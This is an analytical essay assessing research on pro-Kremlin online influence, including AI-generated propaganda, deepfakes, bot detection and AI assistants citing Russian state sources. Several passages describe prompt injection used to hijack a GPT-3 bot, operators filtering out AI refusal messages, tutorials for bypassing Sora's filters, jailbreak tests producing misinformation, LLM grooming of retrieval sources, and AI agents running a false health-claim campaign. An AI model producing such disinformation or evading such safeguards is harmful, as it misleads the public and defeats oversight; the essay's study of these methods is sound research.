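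A recent comment by the Centre's director, Jānis Sārts, illustrates the critics' worry. According to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), he sees the support in Latvia's 2012 referendum for making Russian a second official language as a sign of how deeply Russian influence mechanisms had taken hold. Many Russian speakers had an obvious reason of their own to vote for the proposal, so their votes are poor evidence of manipulation.

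Sārts also made what is probably the best argument for the Centre's approach. He said that Russian operations still follow methods the KGB developed in the 1970s to exploit people's existing fears and doubts. If so, the operations make use of sincere opinions, and analysts who ignored every sincere-looking post would miss these campaigns. Fredheim's use of the label fits this argument, because he treats it as a filter for finding the narratives most worth an analyst's time.

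The label is a reasonable filter, but it misleads readers who take the number of hostile posts as the amount of manipulation. To estimate that amount, analysts would have to work out what share of those posts came from bots, fake accounts or coordinated groups. Fredheim published bot shares and a timeline of hostility in the 2023/1 issue but did not combine them. The 2025 issue comes closer because it counts coordinated bursts separately for each alignment.

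### Views after two changes at Twitter

The 2023 briefs also examined how changes at Twitter affected the reach of pro-Kremlin accounts. After the invasion, the platform had labelled Russian government and state media accounts and stopped its algorithm from promoting them, a policy known as de-amplification. It ended the policy in late March 2023. Fredheim compared eleven of these accounts before and after the change and found that views per post rose by 60 per cent on average.

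| Account | Change in views (%) |
|---|---|
| Russian embassy in the United States | +150 |
| Actualidad RT (Spanish) | +87 |
| Russian foreign ministry, English | +65 |
| RT Arabic | +48 |
| Russian foreign ministry, Russian | +23 |
| Izvestia, Gazeta | No increase |
| Average of all eleven | +60 |

The most striking result was for the foreign ministry's English account, whose total views rose from 11 million in the 26 days before the change to 34 million in the 26 days after. Much of this increase came from the ministry posting 18 times a day instead of 8. Views per post also rose, from 52,000 to 87,000, but at the old posting rate that would have brought the total to only about 18 million. The figures are not fully consistent, since 18 posts a day at 87,000 views each would give about 41 million.

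Some independent evidence supports the idea that de-amplification had worked. Twitter's own research had suggested that the measures cut engagement with Kremlin propaganda by 49 per cent, and Fredheim cites findings similar to his own from DFRLab and Reset, another research group. He also noticed that a few very successful tweets accounted for most of the increase. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm had started recommending the accounts again, because recommendations help individual posts go viral.

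Big news can also make a few posts go viral, and Finland joined NATO during the weeks after the change. Fredheim had no control group, such as several foreign ministries that Twitter had never restricted, so he could not subtract any general rise in interest or change in the platform. The 60 per cent therefore includes the effect of the policy and of everything else that happened in those weeks.

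The second study followed 117 pro-Kremlin accounts that bought verified status on X, which cost $8 and gave their posts priority in the algorithm. Fredheim found them with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to recognise consistently pro-Kremlin posts about NATO. After verification, their views rose by 109 per cent on average and their retweets by 72 per cent. Most of the accounts, including those of well-known pro-war bloggers such as Rybar, posted mainly in English.

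Accounts that pay for visibility are probably trying to grow in other ways too, so some might have gained viewers anyway. The Hamas-Israel war also complicates the result, because in October 2023 the accounts went from about 3,500 posts a day to more than 6,000 and turned to a subject that the whole world was following. Fredheim knew when each account became verified, so he could have used those that had not yet paid as a control group for the early buyers. If views rose only for the accounts that had just bought verification, the case against X would be much stronger.

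Fredheim also estimated that the 117 accounts could have earned about $127,500 through X's ad revenue sharing. He multiplied 15 billion impressions by an online calculator's rate of $8.50 per million views. The estimate is rough because X's formula is opaque, and it comes to only about $1,100 per account.

### From views to persuasion

Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues concede in the 2025/1 brief that assessments of impact are "largely speculative". They are less careful about reach, since they infer the "broader reach" of Kremlin operations from the number of coordinated bursts, which does not measure how many people saw the posts.

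Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by linking what people saw to what they later thought. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of American Twitter users with data on the accounts they followed in 2016. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian troll accounts, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans. A large total of views can therefore come mostly from a small group who already lean towards the message. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, but it covered one campaign on one platform and cannot rule out effects elsewhere.

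*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a recent study from the Centre, measures exposure more carefully than the 2023 briefs did. It analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The study attributes this mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources rather than to a Russian campaign, because exposure did not increase before the election and answers in Russian about Sweden's election showed a similar pattern, at 20.9 per cent. The answers were also generally factual, so even a citation of Russian state media did not usually mean that the reader got a false answer.

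People who run influence campaigns have reasons to equate attention with success. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a study by Pamment and Tsurtsumia for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, examines leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that runs campaigns for the Kremlin. The firm treated Western reports exposing its work as evidence of its impact. A brief that publicises a campaign's view count without evidence of persuasion may therefore give such a contractor a figure to show its client.

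## Evidence of AI-generated content in pro-Kremlin messaging

The briefs' evidence of AI-generated content is mostly individual cases, such as a fake video of a Ukrainian general and a bot that posted its own refusal to write a comment. Each case shows that somebody used AI in a particular way, but the number of cases found depends on how hard analysts look and how careless the users are.

### The 2023 forecast and the first deepfakes

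In Virtual Manipulation Brief 2023/1, published a few months after GPT-4 came out, Fredheim warned that language models would defeat the usual ways of finding fake accounts. Those methods relied on copied text, repetitive names and profile pictures that did not fit the name. Good models rarely leave such traces, and they could now let a hundred fake accounts each attack NATO in different words.

Fredheim also saw reasons for optimism, because careless users of these models exposed themselves. Commercial models refuse some requests, and an operator who connects one directly to a social media account may publish the refusal as a post. In spring 2023, analysts found large numbers of fake accounts by searching for phrases like "As an AI language model". Twitter users had also used prompt injection to take over a GPT-3 bot that posted about remote jobs. They sent it tweets with new instructions,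 which made it publish absurd tweets and its own operating instructions. He suggested that researchers could use the same technique on suspected propaganda bots.

He expected serious propagandists to avoid using ChatGPT in their main operations, because OpenAI logs every interaction under US jurisdiction and could pass the evidence to the police. If he was right, published refusals come mainly from amateurs, while more careful operators would run open models on their own computers, where nobody else keeps a log.

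The next issue, 2023/2, collected real examples of fakes. Fredheim described a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person) in which General Zaluzhny, then commander of Ukraine's armed forces, appeared to call for a coup. Ukrainians responded with joke deepfakes, including one in which Zaluzhny explained that he and President Zelensky had only disagreed about whether to strike Kerch or Sevastopol. Fredheim attributed the original to the Kremlin but did not explain how he knew.

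Fredheim also reported a growing trend towards fake audio, which is harder to debunk quickly and which few tools can detect. His examples were fake clips of a Slovak party leader discussing rigging an election, the British opposition leader Keir Starmer swearing, and the mayor of London backing pro-Palestinian protests on Armistice Day. The Starmer clip had more than 1.5 million views. Three clips are not enough to establish a trend, and he linked none of them to Russia.

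### Comment bots and a network with few readers

For the 2024/1 issue, Osavul's analysts searched X for AI refusal messages and then read the other posts by the same accounts. This works better than counting refusals, because a single refusal can expose an account whose other comments look human. The bots wrote mostly about American politics, religion and the economy, which the analysts took as a sign of preparation for the 2024 US election. The link to the Kremlin is weak, because someone building up accounts to sell to advertisers would probably choose the same popular subjects.

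Some bots tried to comment on photos and videos. Many attempts failed, but a few bots described the picture correctly. Osavul's analysts gave one of these photos to LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, and got a description close to the bot's, with some identical words. On Facebook and X, bots also replied to one another under news outlets' posts, raising objections and answering them.

The largest case in the 2024 issue of the Virtual Manipulation Brief was a network of 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites, all in Russian. Software copied political news from large sites, while a language model wrote filler text and fictitious articles from a common template. Each Telegram post linked to one of the websites and to two other channels in the network, rarely with the same pair twice. The websites' addresses had a similar format, which suggests that one administrator ran them all.

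Some of the network's posts were not AI-generated. For example, it passed on a claim by Scott Ritter, a commentator and former US intelligence officer, that no NATO unit would hold out against the Russians for more than a week.

The figures show that the network was cheap to run but had few readers. The 130 channels had 4,675 subscribers in total, about 36 each. The 46 channels that impersonated American celebrities and politicians had more than ninety times as many. The 13 websites together drew about 50,000 visitors a month, but even that may be too high, because Osavul's analysts considered the sharp rises and falls in traffic inauthentic. The issue's summary nevertheless says that the automatic links significantly amplified the "reach and impact" of such networks.

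The evidence about who ran the operation is mixed. Most of the websites had taken part in earlier influence operations in Ukraine, which is a good reason for suspicion. The analysts also found that Brand Analytics, a Russian company whose owner has many government contracts, had analysed the traffic of at least two of the sites. This is much weaker evidence, because such a company can also have private customers.

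A site with few human readers might still be useful if search engines and AI systems read it. Dense links between pages are an old way to raise a site's search ranking, and the network's rotating links would suit that purpose. Osavul's analysts did not discuss this possibility, but the Centre later investigated whether AI assistants pick up material from hostile sites.

### Deceptive and disclosed use in 2025

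Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues reported several new cases in the 2025/1 brief, including deepfakes of President Macron and altered videos of billboards in Berlin for the Immortal Regiment, a Russian commemoration in which people carry portraits of relatives who fought in the Second World War. These fakes work only if viewers take them for real recordings. The brief also mentions illustrations by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which openly labelled them as made with AI.

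Like a newspaper cartoon, an AI-generated illustration that is labelled as such does not mislead readers about its origin, even if the article beside it is false. If analysts counted these illustrations together with AI content that hides its origin, they would record a rise in AI propaganda whenever Russian editors replaced illustrators with image generators.

### Why the refusals disappeared

None of the briefs estimates what share of posts is AI-generated, and refusals cannot provide such an estimate. The number that analysts find depends on several things at once:

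refusals found = AI-written posts × share that are refusals × share the operator fails to filter out × share the analysts collect

Suppose the analysts collect every post and find 50 refusals. If one AI-written post in 1,000 is a published refusal, there are about 50,000 AI-written posts, but if the ratio is one in 100,000, there are about five million. Nobody outside the operation knows which ratio is right.

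By 2025, the refusals had disappeared from the Centre's data. Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues inferred that the operators had become more sophisticated and were perhaps running models locally. This fits Fredheim's prediction in 2023/2 that uncensored open models would make such traces rarer. But there are other explanations, because the number of refusals falls to zero if any one of the four terms does.

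Operators may have added a filter. A few lines of code can discard any output that contains the words "AI language model", and the operator can keep using the same commercial system. The companies may also have changed how often their models refuse and how they word refusals, in which case the old search phrases would miss the new refusals.

Alternatively, there may have been fewer bots. If the operators of the 2024 accounts were preparing for the US election, they had less reason to keep the accounts running after November 2024.

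The 2025 redesign of data collection could also be responsible. The 2024 bots mostly commented on American domestic affairs, so a system designed to collect posts about NATO and Ukraine could easily miss their posts.

Analysts could test some of these explanations. Running the old collection method alongside the new one for a few weeks would show whether the new method was missing refusals that accounts still posted. Analysts could also recheck the accounts found in 2024. If those accounts had gone silent, the likely reason would be lower activity or removal by the platform. If they were still posting in the same style, the operators had probably added a filter or changed models.

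It is harder to tell whether a bot uses a filter or a local model, but prompt injection might reveal which. Researchers could send a suspected bot a harmless request that commercial models usually refuse. A bot with a filter would probably stay silent, while one running an unrestricted model would answer. AI companies could also check their logs to see whether a known operator had stopped using their systems while its accounts kept posting.

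### Using detectors instead

Analysts can also run AI-detection software over every post they collect and calculate the share it flags. The Centre did this in a study separate from the briefs, *AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024), which collected German and Russian posts about farmers' protests and the grain crisis in Europe from January to March 2024. The detectors flagged the text or image in 548 of 25,094 Facebook posts and 478 of 25,403 VK posts, about 2 per cent on each platform. The posts came from all sorts of users, so these figures do not measure the share of pro-Kremlin messaging that is AI-generated.

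The detectors' error rates are too uncertain to support an estimate of such a small share. Haiduchyk and colleagues tested their text detectors on ten human and ten AI-written texts in each language. The best one caught seven of the ten AI texts in German and flagged no human texts. In Russian it caught all ten but also flagged one human text. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of human texts would make no mistakes on ten of them about four times in five, so the test can't rule out that most of the flagged texts were false alarms.

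Detectors are also easy to fool. In 2023/2, Fredheim gave one a low-resolution copy of an AI-generated image, and the probability it assigned to the image being AI-generated fell from 97 to 0.1 per cent.

The clearest campaign in the farm data claimed that Ukrainian wheat was full of toxins and pesticides. The detector flagged 23 identical Facebook posts with this message, which amounts to one judgement counted 23 times. Haiduchyk and colleagues found 211 more posts with similar wording on Facebook, VK and X, including versions in French, Dutch and Romanian. Some of these scored lower on the detector, and the researchers assumed that someone had edited them after a model wrote the first draft, but people could also have written them from scratch. The evidence of coordination is better than the evidence of AI generation, since different accounts published the same text within the same minute.

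### Videos of weeping soldiers

An independent investigation from January 2026 had the same difficulty with video. The news agency AFP carried it out for GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network. *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026) examined more than 70 accounts that shared AI-generated images and videos of Ukrainian soldiers crying, surrendering or begging not to go to the front. The clips began to spread in November 2025, during the battle for Pokrovsk, and some received millions of views.

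Many of the videos appeared to come from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and some still carried its logo. A visible logo, like a published refusal, identifies only careless users. AFP found tutorials, many of them in Russian, on removing the logo and bypassing the content filters. These traces were disappearing even though people were still using a commercial product, which is a reason to take seriously the simpler explanations for the missing refusals.

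AFP could not establish who made the videos. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, thought their similarity across platforms and languages might point to coordination, but said there was no clear evidence. She added that some users might just want to earn money from popular TikTok clips. The Telegram channel Rezident, which one research firm connects to Russian military intelligence, also shared such videos, though someone else may have made them.

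Pro-Ukrainian accounts also used AI, in clips of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment. A count of AI videos about the war would therefore have to separate the two sides to measure pro-Kremlin use.

GADMO also quotes a count of 1,605 fact-checks that European organisations published in December 2025, of which 252, a record 16 per cent, dealt with AI-generated content. Fact-checkers choose striking and popular claims, and these covered every subject, so the figure does not show how common AI-generated content is in posts generally or in pro-Kremlin ones.

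### What AI systems could do

The Centre has since tested what propagandists could do with current tools. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tried to get eight language models to break their safety rules. The share of attempts that produced misinformation ranged from 5.75 per cent for one of Anthropic's Claude models to 80 per cent for an open model with its safety training removed. On war and conflict, the highest rate was 95 per cent.

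These results make one part of the 2025 inference more plausible. An operator can obtain a model that rarely refuses, and analysts who search for refusals would rarely detect its use. The results do not show that any pro-Kremlin operator has switched to such a model.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a group of AI agents that ran a seven-day campaign of false health claims, reached more than 85,000 users and led 347 real people to repeat its points. They do not say whether the campaign took place on real platforms or in a simulation. In a simulation, the 347 people would be a product of the researchers' assumptions, whereas a live campaign would have exposed anxious patients to false claims about heart medication, and one would expect the researchers to explain how they had protected those patients.

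The report states that adversaries "now deploy" such systems, but its evidence is about what someone could build. According to Daily Baltic, Sārts, the Centre's director, made a similar claim in December 2026, saying that AI was giving new force to old Russian methods. He may well be right, but he was offering an expert opinion rather than a measurement.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also want Western militaries to develop the same tools for offensive use. If governments follow this advice, analysts will have even less reason to treat an AI-written post as a sign of Russian involvement.

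### What AI assistants cite

*LLM grooming, measured*, a study by the Centre, examines AI assistants' answers about the Latvian election rather than AI-generated messaging. LLM grooming means flooding the web with content so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. According to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account of the study by the Estonian blog Propastop, the researchers put 54 questions to four assistants in three languages over ten weeks around the vote on 3 October. They collected an average of about 28 answers for each combination of question, language and assistant.

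This design avoids the main weakness of collecting cases, which is that analysts can include only the AI-written posts they happen to find, and nobody knows how many others there are. Here, the researchers fixed the questions in advance, counted every answer, and recorded whether each one cited a listed source, so they could calculate the percentage that did and compare it between languages and weeks.

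| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences (%) | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| English | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Latvian | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The percentages still depend on the choice of questions. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80 per cent of answers cited hostile sources. The wider measure also depends on the researchers' judgement of which outlets follow Kremlin narratives. They included bb.lv, a Russian-language site operating in Latvia, which was the source the assistants cited most. Without such outlets the Russian figure falls by almost half but remains well above the other two.

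Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blamed the assistants' retrieval of sources rather than a campaign, partly because there was no rise before the election. The origin of the citations also supports this explanation. The Pravda network, a group of websites that researchers suspect of LLM grooming, supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Most came from openly Russian bodies such as the foreign ministry and the news site Sputnik.

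The differences between assistants support the same explanation. The assistants all had the same web to search, but 57.5 per cent of Gemini's Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, compared with 41.4 per cent for Claude, 20 per cent for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8 per cent for OpenAI's search. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. Both outlets were still publishing, so the most likely cause is a change in Claude's search or filtering.

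That change also slightly complicates the finding of no rise before the vote, because a drop in Claude's citations could hide an increase in another assistant's. Separate timelines for the four assistants would show whether this happened. A steady effort over many years would also produce no rise before an election, and according to Propastop the study did not fully investigate whether propaganda had entered the models' training data. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against a special election campaign than against seeding in general.

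Even when an answer was accurate, the assistant could lend its sources undeserved credibility. Only 5.4 per cent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

Other tests have produced very different percentages, largely because they asked different questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found that 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. It attributed these references to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose such subjects, and about 70 per cent of the answers from two models repeated contested or false claims. In the Latvian study, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids are unlikely to be the main cause there.

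The effect of language also depends on which languages researchers include. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. It reported in October 2025 that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, notes that the language of the question made little difference in that test. But the test did not include Russian, and the large gap in the Centre's study is between Russian and other languages.

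Chatbot rankings go out of date quickly. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions in September 2025 and found that Gemini relied least on Kremlin sources. A year later, Gemini had the highest rate in the Centre's study. Four questions are too few for a reliable ranking, but the companies also change their search systems often, as Claude's sudden drop shows.

Deliberately planted falsehoods can still get into AI assistants' answers. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. When an accusation is new, an assistant may find few reliable pages about it. The Centre's fixed list of questions would probably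 miss a falsehood that appeared halfway through the ten weeks, so analysts still need to collect individual cases.
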